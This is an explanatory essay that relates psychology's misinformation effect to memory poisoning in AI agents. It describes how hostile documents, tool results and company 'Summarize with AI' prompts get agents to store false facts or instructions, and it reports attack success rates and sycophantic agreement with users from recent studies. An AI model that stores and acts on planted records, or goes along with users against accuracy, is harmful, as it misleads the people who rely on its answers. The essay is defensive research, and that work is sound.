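# Which kinds of remembered facts are most vulnerable to planted misinformation in AI agents

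## The misinformation experiment and the memory of an AI agent

People's reports of an event they witnessed become less accurate after they are exposed to false information about it, and they often report the false detail as their own memory. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. Fifty years of experiments have shown that some details are easier to distort than others, and that the effect depends heavily on how well the witness remembered the original detail and where the false version came from.

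A similar problem has now appeared in AI agents. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a file system or an email account. Many agents keep notes between sessions so that users don't have to explain the same project again, but a false statement in those notes can affect the agent's work months later. A planted fact is a false statement that someone causes an agent to store or use as a memory. It is largely unknown whether planted facts succeed under the same conditions as false details do in people, because most of the evidence on agents comes from security researchers, who were measuring how often attacks work rather than testing a theory of memory.

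### Event, false information, test

The modern experiments date from the early 1970s. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus had been studying memory for words and general knowledge and turned to eyewitnesses because she wanted a subject with practical uses. The name "misinformation effect" caught on only in the late 1980s.

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked after each one how fast the cars had been going. Only the verb in the question varied, with nine students to each verb. Students who read that the cars "smashed" into each other estimated 40.8 mph on average. The mean was 39.3 mph for "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted". The true speed made far less difference. Four of the films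 showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the students' mean estimates were 37.7 mph for a 20 mph crash and 39.7 and 36.1 mph for two 40 mph crashes.

A higher estimate does not prove that the memory changed, because a student unsure whether to answer 30 or 40 might choose 40 only because of the verb. Loftus and Palmer therefore ran a second experiment, which tested a detail that the speed question had not mentioned. They showed 150 students a film of a crash, then asked fifty of them the "smashed" question, fifty the "hit" question, and fifty nothing about speed. A week later they asked all the students whether they had seen broken glass. The film had shown none. Sixteen of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of the group with no speed question. The gap was smaller but still present among students who gave similar speed estimates, so the verb had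 an effect beyond raising the estimate.

Nobody in that experiment stated outright that there was glass. Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978), in *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, made the false information explicit, and their design became the template for the field. It has three stages:

1. **Event.** Students watched 30 colour slides in which a red Datsun stops at a corner, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. Half saw a stop sign at the corner and half a yield sign.
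2. **False information.** They answered 20 questions. One asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the stop sign, or, in the other version, at the yield sign. The question was about the passing car, and it took the sign for granted.
3. **Memory test.** After 20 minutes of unrelated reading, they saw pairs of slides and picked the one they had seen before.

In the first experiment, with 195 students, 75% chose correctly when the question had named the right sign and 41% when it had named the wrong one. Textbooks often cite this pair of numbers, but it overstates the harm, because a question that names the right sign is also a reminder. The better baseline is a detail that nobody mentioned. In the second experiment, 19 of the 30 people whose question mentioned no sign chose correctly, compared with 13 of the 30 whose question named the wrong one. The fifth experiment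 used new slides with four critical objects, such as a pair of skis or a shovel leaning against a tree, and gave the false details in a written description supposedly from another viewer. Its 80 participants were right 70.8% of the time about objects that the description left alone and 55.3% of the time about objects that it got wrong.

A detail about which something false was said is called a misled item, and any other detail is a control item. The misinformation effect is the difference between the two, here 15.5 percentage points. In the fifth experiment, each object was a control item for some people and a misled item for others, so the gap could not arise just because one object, such as the shovel, was unusually easy to forget. Psychologists treat this comparison as essential. Brassil, O’Mahony and Greene (2024) excluded studies without a valid control for the misled items from their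 systematic review, *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?*

The largest of the 1978 experiments, with 648 students, varied the timing of the misleading question. When it came right after the slides, 46% later chose the correct sign. When it came just before the test, up to a week after the slides, 31.5% did, well below the 50% that guessing would give.

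To check whether the students were merely going along with the questionnaire, Loftus and colleagues told participants in the second experiment that the questions might have named a sign they never saw, and asked them to report both what they had seen and what the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled people who had picked the wrong slide, only 12% got both right. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) repeated the timing experiment online with an accident filmed in a video game and found the effect again. They also found that compliance explains some of the effect, which shrank but persisted when people had four options and could bet points on their answers. Researchers have long disputed what happens to the original memory in cases that compliance doesn't explain.

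A recent study that tested many details per person is more informative about the size of the effect than one traffic sign. In *Distress reactions and susceptibility to misinformation for an analogue trauma event*, Sharma, Spearing and colleagues (2024) showed 243 people a film of a fatal car crash and then played them a spoken "summary". Of 18 critical details, the summary got six wrong, repeated six correctly and omitted six, and they rotated the details through these roles across three versions. The odds of a correct answer were 2.35 times as high on control items as on misled items for open questions, and 2.39 times as high for true-or-false questions. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so this does not mean 2.35 times as many right answers. For a typical participant, the fitted model implies about 63% correct on control items and 42% on misled items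 for open questions, and about 69% and 48% for true-or-false questions.

The meta-analysis *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* pools 480 studies with 59,079 participants and reports an average effect of 0.735 standard deviations, which is substantial. Results vary so widely around that average that it predicts little about any one detail in any one setting, so each condition is worth considering separately.

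### Where an agent keeps what it knows

An agent can draw a fact from three places. The first is the model's weights, the numerical values set during training, which let the model name the capital of France without looking it up. The second is the current context, the text the model is processing now, such as the user's messages, open documents and tool output. That text is gone when the session ends. The third is the memory store, a set of records that the agent keeps outside the model and reads back in later sessions.

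For example, Dana works on the user's team and has read-only access to the customer database. No model learned this in training, so nothing in the weights can contradict a false version. If the user mentions Dana's access on Monday, it is in the agent's context that day, but the agent will know it on Thursday only if it saved a record or looks it up again. If the agent also reads a document on Monday containing the false claim that Dana is an administrator, three things have to happen before that claim does damage on Thursday.

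Planted misinformation must first be **written** to memory. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) describes two common arrangements. In one, the model selects what to save and calls a memory tool. In the other, a separate program, the memory manager, goes through the conversation afterwards and selects what to keep. Either way, the record usually comes from **consolidation**, the rewriting of a conversation into short stored statements or summaries. For example, a note that somebody thinks Dana may have got administrator rights last week can become "Dana has administrator access". The shorter version omits the doubt. It also omits who expressed it, which matters for source monitoring, the process of judging where a remembered item came from.

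The next stage is **retrieval**. On Thursday the user asks whether Dana can run a script that deletes old customer records. Some systems search the store for the records closest in meaning to the request, some have another model choose the relevant ones, and some put the whole store into the context every time. The last stage is **use**. Once the false record is in its context, the agent may tell the user that Dana can run the script, or it may ignore the record or check the access system before answering.

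Pulipaka and colleagues write this down in two lines:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

M is the store before Monday's session and U is Monday's input, which consists of the user's request and any attached document. The writing function W turns these into new records, which join the old ones to form M′. On Thursday a new request U′ arrives, the retrieval function R picks relevant records from M′, and the model G produces the answer y from the request and those records. Monday's document does not appear in the second line, so it can affect the answer only through the store, even if the document itself is long gone. The ∪ in the first line means that records accumulate, so the store can contain both "read-only" and "administrator", and R and G determine which one affects the answer. Some real memory tools, however, can also replace or delete a record.

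This case matches the human experiment closely but not perfectly. Dana's true access level corresponds to the traffic sign, the document to the misleading question, and Thursday's request to the memory test. In the laboratory, however, every participant reads the question and takes the test, whereas a planted fact may never enter the agent's memory, and even if it does, no later request may involve it.

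A direct test of the human predictions would give an agent the true access levels of, say, twenty colleagues, plant false ones for ten, and later ask about all twenty. An agent with a poor memory will get some access levels wrong even without planted misinformation, and only the ten control items can show how many. Attack studies seldom use this design. Pulipaka and colleagues report three measures of how often fabricated memories succeed at each stage, but they don't subtract errors on matched control items, so their results test the human predictions only indirectly.

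### Why vulnerability is a product of stages

Because a planted fact has to pass all three stages, its overall chance of success is a product. With invented numbers: if an agent writes 60% of planted facts, retrieves 90% of those it wrote when a relevant request comes, and uses 80% of those it retrieved, then

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.43

and somewhat more than two in five planted facts end up shaping an answer. Halving any one of the rates halves the result, so a designer can work on whichever stage is cheapest to fix.

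The figure of 0.43 applies to a single later request, but a stored record can come up many times. If each relevant session carried an independent chance of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, the chance of at least one wrong answer after three sessions would be 0.6 × (1 − 0.28³), or about 0.59. This estimate may be too high because the sessions may not be independent: a model that ignored a record once may well ignore it again. Still, with enough sessions the total approaches its upper limit of 0.6, the writing rate. For facts that an agent consults often, such as who may access a database, this is a reason to protect the writing stage most strongly.

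Multiplying the rates is valid when each rate is measured on the facts that survived the previous stage and all the rates come from the same mix of facts and requests. The stages need not be independent. Measuring them on separate samples can give a wrong result. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all planted facts concern food preferences and half concern access rights. The agent writes every food preference to memory but acts on only 20% of them. It writes only 20% of the false access rights but acts on every one it has written. Retrieval never fails. Measured separately over all facts, writing and use both average 0.6, which suggests a success rate of 0.36. The true rate is 0.2 for each kind of fact, and therefore 0.2 overall.

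Pulipaka and colleagues tested six models that were current in spring 2026. They tested writing to memory separately from retrieval and use, partly to see which stage had failed and partly because a model that stores few memories leaves few to test at the later stages. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, stored only 15 of the 200 fabricated memories aimed at the agent's actions, so only those 15 would have been available for the later tests. For fabricated memories about matters such as the user's preferences and beliefs, whether GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more vulnerable depended on the stage. GPT-5.4, managing its own memory, stored 99.4% of them, but when one was in its context during a related conversation, the memory influenced the conversation only 42% of the time. The corresponding rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 64.2% and 69%.

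Retrieval depended mostly on topic. For the same kind of memory, a manager that chose records for the model retrieved 90–95% of them when the new conversation was on a related subject and 3–8% when it was not. A false record about Dana's access is therefore nearly harmless while the user plans a holiday, but likely to be retrieved when somebody asks about her permissions. Pulipaka and colleagues also found that, in related conversations, between 41.0% and 73.9% of the memories about preferences and beliefs got through the whole chain, depending on the model. For memories aimed at the agent's actions, the range was 3.0% to 66.0%.

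Consolidation strongly affects the first factor. The separate memory manager received only the user's request and the model's reply, never the document, so a false claim could reach the store only if it appeared in the reply. This arrangement cut the writing rate from 64.2% to 13.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 99.4% to 80.4% for GPT-5.4. The share of fabricated memories that ended up in the store also depended on the manager, ranging from 24.3% to 63.8% across five managers given the same conversations. In doubtful cases, cautious managers often wrote nothing, while permissive ones saved the false preference.

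### How a false claim gets in

A claim about Dana can reach the agent by at least five routes.

| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| The user | The user misremembers Dana's rights, or pastes in text that somebody else wrote |
| A document | A web page, email or shared file contains the claim |
| A tool result | A lookup in the staff directory returns a wrong or altered entry |
| Another agent | The agent that handles new accounts passes the claim on in a message |
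| The agent's own summary | "Dana asked for administrator access" becomes "Dana has administrator access" |

The last route needs no attacker, though an attacker could word a document to make the slip more likely. Pulipaka and colleagues limited their attacker to outside content such as documents, with no access to the store, the model's internals or the later conversation. The high writing rates are more worrying because the attacker had such limited access.

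A planted fact is easy to confuse with a planted command, an invented answer or an outdated fact. A planted command is an instruction to the agent, such as to approve Dana's requests without checking, and it can do harm without stating anything false. An invented answer has no record behind it, as when the model makes up an access level for Dana. An outdated fact was true when the agent wrote it, as when Dana was an administrator until she changed teams. The agent may tell the user that Dana is an administrator because of a planted fact, an invention or an old record, and the only way to find out which is to check the store and its history. The remedies also differ, since a date on the record exposes an outdated fact but does nothing against a planted one.

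A memory can also differ in kind from the text that caused the agent to save it. In the study by Pulipaka and colleagues, the documents contained instructions meant to make the assistant save something. The assistant often saved a plain statement about the user, such as a liking for some brand, which a filter that looks for commands in the memory store would let through.

Companies are already trying to influence what AI assistants remember. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, written for this purpose. Most were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, which also asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Every case involved a real business promoting itself, in fields that included health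 and finance. This route is hard to classify because the company writes the request, but the assistant receives it as the user's message.

Most of these prompts tried to plant something closer to a command than a fact, since telling an assistant to remember a website as a trusted source is in effect telling it to keep citing that site. The most aggressive prompts came nearer to planting facts, because they tried to store whole product descriptions, with features and selling points. Microsoft counted attempts and doesn't report how many assistants stored anything. It says success varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviours no longer worked in its own assistant, Copilot.

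Commercial products also stored planted memories in a smaller check, in which Pulipaka and colleagues manually tested, on live websites, a sample of the attacks that had worked in their simulations. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the intended memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi K2.6 did so in 22. These results show that the simulations resemble the real products, but they don't measure how often a new attack would succeed, because the sample contained only attacks that had already worked.

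## What a wrong answer from memory can mean

When a misled witness reports the false detail, the answer alone does not show what happened to the memory of the true one. Loftus and Hoffman (1989) discuss a witness called Mike, who recalls a screwdriver from an event that actually involved a hammer. He had heard about the screwdriver afterwards. His mistake has at least five possible explanations:

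1. Overwriting: the screwdriver replaced the hammer in Mike's memory, and nothing of the hammer is left.
2. Competition: Mike has memories of both tools, and the question brings back the screwdriver.
3. Source confusion: Mike remembers the screwdriver but thinks he saw it, when he only heard about it.
4. Gap filling: Mike never noticed the hammer, or soon forgot it, and the screwdriver fills the gap.
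5. Going along: Mike remembers the hammer but says "screwdriver", because he trusts the other account more than his own memory or thinks the questioner wants that answer.

These can combine. If Mike remembers both tools, one reason he might choose the screwdriver is that he is confused about where it came from. A gap can also be partial. According to fuzzy-trace theory, which Brassil and colleagues summarise, people store both the exact detail and its general meaning, or gist. If Mike kept only the gist, that somebody had a tool, "screwdriver" fits as well as "hammer".

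A careful interviewer may still get Mike to recall the hammer if he has both memories, has confused their sources, or is going along with the suggestion. That is impossible if he never stored a memory of the hammer or if the screwdriver has replaced it.

### A test without the false detail

In 1985 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that a drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean the original memory was damaged.

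Suppose 100 people see the hammer, and 40 still remember it when they have to choose between a hammer and a screwdriver. If nobody has mentioned a screwdriver to them, the 40 choose correctly and the other 60 guess. Half the guesses are right, so this control group scores 40 + 30 = 70%.

Another 100 people hear about the screwdriver, and again 40 remember the hammer. Of the 60 who have forgotten the hammer, 40 choose the screwdriver because they remember hearing about it. The remaining 20 guess, and 10 of them are right. The misled group therefore gets 40 + 10 = 50 answers right, or 50%, which is 20 points below the control group, although the misinformation has not damaged anyone's memory of the hammer.

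McCloskey and Zaragoza solved this by leaving the suggested item out of the test. If people choose between the hammer and, say, a wrench that nobody has mentioned, remembering the screwdriver no longer helps them decide. All 60 who forgot the hammer have to guess, and both groups score 70%. If the misinformation had instead made 20 of the 40 people who remembered the hammer forget it, 80 people would be guessing and the misled group would score 20 + 40 = 60%.

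In general, let r be the share of people who remember the original, s the share of the others who choose the suggested item because they remember it, and d the share of original memories that the misinformation destroys. Then:

gap on the ordinary test, with no damage = (1 − r) × s / 2

gap on the modified test = r × d / 2

With r = 0.4 and s = 2/3, the ordinary test gives the 20-point gap. The modified test's gap doesn't depend on s, so only damage to the original memory affects it. McCloskey and Zaragoza found no misinformation effect with their modified test.

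Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985) replied in *The Fate of Memory* that the "no impairment" hypothesis was plausible but that the test might not be enough to establish it. One difficulty is that the test could miss a small impairment. If misinformation destroyed five of the 40 memories, the gap under the second formula would be only 2.5 points, and an experimenter would need more than 5,000 answers per group to have a good chance of detecting it.

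Equal scores on the modified test don't mean misinformation is harmless, either. Someone who remembers both tools might say "screwdriver" to a police officer and still pick the hammer when the only alternative is a wrench. Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, replaced the forced choice with yes-or-no questions. A witness can then accept both the hammer and the screwdriver, or reject both, which a choice between two items would hide.

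### Evidence that both memories can survive

Brain imaging offers another way to look for the original memory. In *Cross-stage neural pattern similarity in the hippocampus predicts false memory* (2023), Shao, Li and colleagues showed 57 students eight picture stories, such as one about the theft of a phone. Three hours later, the students read accounts that changed some details, for instance turning a blue candy box into a red one. The next day, they chose among the original detail, the false one and a new one. They picked the false detail 42% of the time and the new one 14% of the time.

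The researchers compared activity in the hippocampus, a brain region central to memory, across the three stages. When students read about the red box, the pattern resembled the one from the blue-box picture more than those from the other 49 pictures in the story. On average, the original memory was still present when students read the false version, which counts against gap filling as the whole explanation. When students later gave the false answer, hippocampal activity matched the patterns from both the original picture and the false description. If the false description had overwritten the original, only the pattern from the false description should have remained.

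These are averages over many details, so some of the original details may still have been missing. The test's wording could also have reminded students of the scenes. Shao and colleagues respond that the pattern from the false description was stronger for false answers than for true ones, which rereading alone would not explain. This argument doesn't apply to the pattern from the original picture, which did not differ reliably between kinds of answer. The original pattern also wasn't detectable in the hippocampus when students answered correctly, although it was in other brain regions. The study supports competition between two memories, but the answer doesn't simply depend on which memory has the stronger trace in the hippocampus.

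In another imaging experiment, reported in *Warning before misinformation exposure modulates memory encoding*, Karanian, Thomas and Race (2024) showed people a silent film of a burglary and then played them a spoken account with false details. Stronger activity in visual regions during the test was associated with fewer false answers, and stronger activity in auditory regions with more. People seem to have answered better when they drew on what they had seen rather than what they had heard, though this is a correlation.

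Knowing what people remembered before the misinformation would help separate gap filling from the other explanations. In Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Shared memories of event details in the human brain*, 43 people retold the stories before and after reading false versions. Someone who first describes a man behind a lamp post and later puts him behind a tree must have stored the lamp post. The false details were rarer than other wrong details in the first retelling and more common in the second. But the study counts a false memory whenever the false detail appears only in the second retelling, so its total includes false memories from people who had never mentioned the true detail.

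Gap filling appears to be common. Brassil and colleagues report that people accept more misinformation when something divided their attention during the event. But people with exceptionally detailed memories of their own lives are also susceptible, so poor storage can't be the only cause. Of the five explanations, complete overwriting has the weakest support in people.

### The same explanations in an agent

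Each explanation has a counterpart in agents. In every row below, the agent wrongly tells the user that Dana, who has read-only access, can delete customer records.

| Explanation | What happened | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | "Administrator" replaced "read-only" in Dana's record | The store before and after the change |
| Competition | The store holds both records, and the false one won | The store, and the records that the search returned |
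| Source confusion | The model took a document's claim for something the user had said | Any saved note of who supplied the claim |
| Gap filling | The agent never saved Dana's true access level | The store before the false claim arrived |
| Going along | The model had the true record in its context but agreed with a user who called Dana an administrator | The same question in neutral wording |

The main difference from people is that developers can read an agent's memory store. A developer who keeps copies of the store can compare Monday's with Thursday's to see whether an entry was overwritten, whereas nobody can look in Mike's memory to see whether the hammer is still there. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for planted instructions, compares the store before and after the session in which the planted text arrives. A language model then judges whether the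 text survived word for word, reworded, in part or not at all. The suite also separates the original planted entry from copies that the agent writes later. An agent that acts on a false record may save a note about what it did, and that note can repeat the falsehood.

The little evidence available suggests that agents often fail to store the true fact, or store it beside the false one. *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026) examined ordinary memory errors in a system that was not under attack. The system missed 58% of the claims it should have recorded at the easiest level of the test and 88% at the hardest. It also tended to add new facts when it should have updated old ones. In that system, planted facts therefore seem more likely to fill gaps or compete with true facts than to overwrite them, though this evidence is indirect.

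Going along with the user is harder to identify, because the memory store may be accurate. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy, in agents with memory. In three memory systems, 61–62% of errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. Agreement with the user is one possible cause, but a model can also misread a record or choose an outdated one.

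Testing an agent again later can help show whether it holds a false belief or was only going along with others. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) exposed 13 models to social influence favouring false versions of facts. The rate at which this shifted GPT-5's answers fell from 31.0% in the short term to 1.7% in the long term, which suggests that GPT-5 was mostly going along. Other models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, kept the false belief.

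Even a complete copy of the store does not show which record caused an answer. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, find out by removing a record and asking again. Let r be the answer with all the retrieved records and r₋ᵢ the answer without record i. The influence of that record is

Δᵢ = d(r, r₋ᵢ)

where d measures how different the two answers are. In the simplest version, d is 0 if the answer stays the same and 1 if it changes.

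This can miss a planted fact that the store holds twice. If two records call Dana an administrator, removing either one changes nothing, so Δ₁ = Δ₂ = 0, and both look harmless. Gao and colleagues therefore also remove records in pairs and compute

Ω₁₂ = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − d(r, r₋₁₂)

where r₋₁₂ is the answer without either record. For the two copies, Ω₁₂ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. If the false answer needs both records together, removing either one changes it, and Ω₁₂ = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so each removal needs several repetitions.

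### What a fair comparison needs

Studies of planted facts in agents need control items as much as human experiments do. Sakib and Das (2026), in *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents*, gave a question-answering agent false memories and found that 82 of 1,064 multiple-choice answers changed. That count includes changes from a wrong answer to the right one, and some answers might have changed on a second run without false memories. A better measure is how often the agent chooses the planted answer, minus how often it chooses that answer when nobody has planted it. Karanian and colleagues measured this baseline in people by counting how often participants picked a false detail that the spoken account had not mentioned.

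Gao and colleagues ran each of their 1,227 cases with and without the planted material, on ten models. Without it, the models answered correctly 91.2–97.1% of the time, and nearly all the other answers were ambiguous or unclear, so the models gave the planted answer at most about 0.1% of the time. With the planted material, they gave that answer in 54.7–66.9% of cases, so almost all of those answers were due to the planting. An experimenter can't test the same person both ways on the same case, because the person would remember the first run.

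Comparisons between kinds of fact also require items of equal difficulty. In Sakib and Das's study, a small model, Phi3-14B, changed 34.5% of its answers on cybersecurity and 17.3% on machine learning. But with clean memory, it had answered only about 60% of the cybersecurity questions in one quiz collection correctly, compared with about 95% of those on machine learning. False claims about cybersecurity may be no easier to plant than those about machine learning when the model is equally accurate on both subjects. Researchers can choose items that the agent answers equally well without misinformation, then rotate them as in the human experiments.

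A single final score also doesn't show which stage failed. *HaluMem* (2025) uses separate answer keys for extracting memories, updating them and answering from them. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) replaces parts of the memory system with perfect versions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent answers 50% of questions correctly on its own, 65% with a perfect search of its own records, and 90% when it receives all the right evidence. Retrieval failures then account for 15 points of the lost accuracy, failures in writing the records for 25, and failures to use the evidence for 10. In a study of planted facts, the perfect search must return both the true record and the false one, or the study can't measure how they compete.

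The weakest stage varies between tests. *EvalMem* (2026) found that retrieval was the most frequent point of failure across seven memory systems, whereas most errors in *MemSyco-Bench* came after retrieval. A rate for one stage can also include failures from an earlier one. Yang and colleagues calculate their retrieval rate over all later sessions, including those in runs where the planted text was never stored. If an agent stores half of all planted texts and retrieves a stored one in half of later sessions, this rate is about 25%. Multiplying it by the 50% writing rate would count the writing failures twice.

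Comparing a planted fact with an empty context may also be a mistake, because other text can change a model's answers too. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, asked five models whether they accepted nine false claims about wind energy. Average acceptance rose from 13.7% to 28.2% when the models first read a passage about some other activity that didn't mention wind energy. Acceptance of matched true statements stayed near 89%, so the passages didn't simply make the models accept everything more readily, though acceptance of the true statements had less room to rise.

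The passages somewhat resembled the false claims. For example, one claim was that the oil in a wind turbine's gearbox needs changing every 500 hours, and one of the passages read before it described a sawmill conveyor whose gearbox needed frequent oil changes. That passage offered an analogy but no evidence about turbines. In a separate experiment on preferences, plain off-topic text about subjects such as baking or astronomy moved the models' average choices by less than two percentage points. The resemblance to the claim may therefore matter more than the extra text, although the two experiments used different tasks.

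A memory study should therefore include both kinds of irrelevant text as baselines. If a planted record raised acceptance of a false claim to 40%, the increase would be about 26 points over an empty context but only about 12 over a similarly structured passage. Zheng and colleagues placed their passages directly before the question, so they did not test whether the effect persists after storage and retrieval.

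Their study also shows how a defence can look better than it is. In a task about everyday decisions, reports of failures elsewhere made models more cautious, and an instruction to evaluate outside information critically reduced this effect by about 37%. But the instruction also made the models more cautious when they had read no reports, and this accounted for the reduction. Similarly, a memory defence might halve the misinformation effect, from 40 points to 20, just by lowering accuracy on control items from 90% to 70% while accuracy on misled items stayed at 50%.

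Finally, models may recognise a famous experiment from their training. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) adapted five classic psychology experiments for language models and varied, among other things, whether the model was told what the experiment was testing. Each experiment led to a different conclusion about whether the models were really susceptible. A model that reads about a red Datsun at a stop sign might reproduce the published human result even if it remembers the sign correctly. Testing with invented facts, such as the access rights of twenty fictional colleagues, makes this less likely.

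## Facts, preferences, instructions and minor details

Psychologists call the details that carry an event's main action central, and the rest peripheral. In a film of a kidnapping, whether the kidnapper had a knife is a central detail, and the number of streetlamps is a peripheral one. Several studies have found that false information distorts memory of peripheral details more easily than of central ones. *Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017) cites four of them, published between 2001 and 2015, including Dalton and Daneman's *Social suggestibility to central and peripheral misinformation* (2006).

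Peripheral details are probably more vulnerable because people pay less attention to them. *The detrimental effects of delay on the endorsement of misleading details* (Shah and Knott, 2023) discusses a theory that people can process only a few cues at once, and that their attention narrows to the most important ones as an event becomes more upsetting. Someone who hardly noticed the streetlamps has little to compare a false description with. If poor memory is the only reason peripheral details are vulnerable, a well-remembered one should be as safe as a central detail.

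### Human evidence on both sides

Shah and Knott compared the two kinds of detail directly. They showed 46 people photographs of an assault, a cemetery and a restaurant. Ten minutes later, the participants answered a questionnaire in which some questions included a false detail. One mentioned a woman's brown top when the top was black. After another ten minutes, the participants chose between the true and false versions of half of the details. They did the same for the other half a week later.

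In the early test, averaged over the three pictures, people chose the false version of 62% of the central details they had been misled about and 26% of control ones, a misinformation effect of 36 percentage points. For peripheral details, they did so 52% and 28% of the time, an effect of 24 points. After a week, the effect had shrunk to 2 points for central details and 7 for peripheral ones. The difference between central and peripheral details was not statistically reliable, and with so few people it could easily be chance. The study does not support the idea that peripheral details are easier to distort, though a larger one might find a modest difference in either direction.

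Peripheral details may normally be more vulnerable because people remember them less well. In this experiment, people didn't remember the central details any better, getting about 33% of the central control items wrong and 28% of the peripheral ones. That would explain why the usual pattern disappeared.

The result also depends on how researchers decide what is central. Shah and Knott asked 30 other people to outline the main information in each picture, and counted a detail as central if at least 70% of them included it. The colour of the woman's top therefore counts as central because the woman does, although a brown top would not change what the scene means. Stille and colleagues counted details as central if they would matter to a real witness of the crime, including the colour of the kidnappers' car. A researcher who counted only the details needed to understand the action might call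 both colours peripheral. Shah and Knott give such differences in method as one possible reason for the field's mixed results.

Misinformation can also change people's memory of central details. In an experiment by Stille and colleagues, 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping and marked how far they agreed with 20 statements about it, such as that the older man wore glasses. The experimenters secretly altered three of each person's answers and then asked the person to explain them. People corrected 61% of the altered answers. When they accepted an alteration, their later memory report moved towards it 68% of the time, whereas 19% of unaltered answers changed at all.

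The 68% probably overstates the risk to an average central detail, because participants may have accepted alterations mostly when they were already unsure. Of all the alterations, including those participants corrected, roughly 27% (0.39 × 0.68) were accepted and shifted the later report. The experiment didn't include peripheral details, so it can't show whether central or peripheral details are more vulnerable.

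Misinformation can also add false details instead of contradicting real ones. Shah and Knott suggested large background objects that were not in the pictures, such as a pigeon on a hedge. In the early test, people wrongly accepted 53% of the objects suggested in the questionnaire and 13% of those not suggested. This 40-point effect is larger than the 24-point effect for contradicted background details, although the questions differed and the researchers did not compare the two statistically. A week later, the effect for added objects had almost disappeared.

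### What could be peripheral to an agent

Whether a fact in an agent's records is central or peripheral depends on the request. Dana's access level, for example, matters for some requests and not for others. In a psychology experiment, the event determines which details are central before the misinformation arrives, but for an agent this may not be determined until a request comes months later. A peripheral fact could therefore be one that the agent does not store, seldom retrieves, does not check, or does not need for its current task, and these have different consequences.

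An agent that never stored a fact, like a witness who never noticed a detail, has nothing to check a false version against. Pulipaka and colleagues reconstructed the memory instructions of several commercial assistants, and those for ChatGPT include rules against saving trivial facts and sensitive data. A rule against trivia may keep out a planted detail, but it also keeps out the true version that would contradict a false one that gets through.

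A fact that the agent rarely retrieves has fewer chances to do harm. Gao and colleagues tested two memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT, with stores of 50, 200 and 500 records. As the store grew from 50 to 500 records, the share of planted answers fell by 11 to 25 percentage points, to between 39% and 44%. But accuracy without planted records also fell, by 1 to 8 points, probably because true records had become harder to find. Changing Mem0 to search by meaning alone, rather than by both meaning and matching words, helped more. The share of planted answers at 500 records dropped to about 21%, and accuracy without planted records rose.

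Whether the agent checks a fact can matter more than how often it uses it. Suppose that a false record has reached the store, that the agent checks it with probability c before each use, and that a check always exposes and removes the falsehood. Over n uses, the expected number of wrong answers is

(1 − c) + (1 − c)² + … + (1 − c)ⁿ

In an invented example, an agent uses one fact 40 times and checks it half the time, and uses another fact twice and never checks it. If both facts are false, the first causes about 1 error and the second causes 2, even though the agent uses the second far less often. The second false record also remains in the store afterwards. This version of "peripheral" is the closest to the human one, since a witness is also unlikely to notice a conflict over a detail that hardly mattered.

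In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, fabricated memories about the user that were already in the context influenced 42–85% of related conversations, depending on the model, but only 0–6% of unrelated ones, where the task didn't need them. This seems to be the opposite of the human finding, but the tests differ. Witnesses in a memory test are asked directly about the peripheral detail, whereas the unrelated conversations included no questions about the planted memory and showed only whether it affected the agent's responses anyway.

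Neither of these agent studies varied how important the true fact was when the agent first came across it, so both are indirect evidence about peripheral details. A direct test could give an agent project notes with 20 facts that the project depends on and 20 mentioned in passing, all equally easy to recall. The researchers would plant false versions of half the facts of each kind and compare the misinformation effect between the two kinds.

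### Four kinds of planted record

Security researchers more often sort planted records by what they are about. Gao and colleagues use four types: facts, preferences, instructions and states. For Dana's team, a planted fact might be that Dana is an administrator, a preference that the user likes short reports, an instruction that the agent should copy Dana in on every report, and a state that Monday's backup has finished.

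Protecting these types of memory requires different checks. The agent can check a fact about Dana's access in the access system, and the state of a backup by looking at the backup itself. Only the user can confirm a preference. For an instruction, the agent would have to check who gave it. The human experiments dealt almost entirely with facts about a past event, so they offer little guidance on the other types.

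Gao and colleagues built their test suite from 25 scenarios of each type, spread over five areas of work such as programming and office tasks. They varied the wording to get 12,760 candidate cases and filtered these automatically. People then reviewed the remaining 2,575 and rejected 1,007 as unrealistic, too obvious or otherwise faulty. The final 1,227 cases were unevenly split, with 661 preferences, 277 facts, 157 states and 132 instructions. Undefended models gave the planted answer in 62.6% of cases overall, but because of this split, that figure reflects preferences more than any other type.

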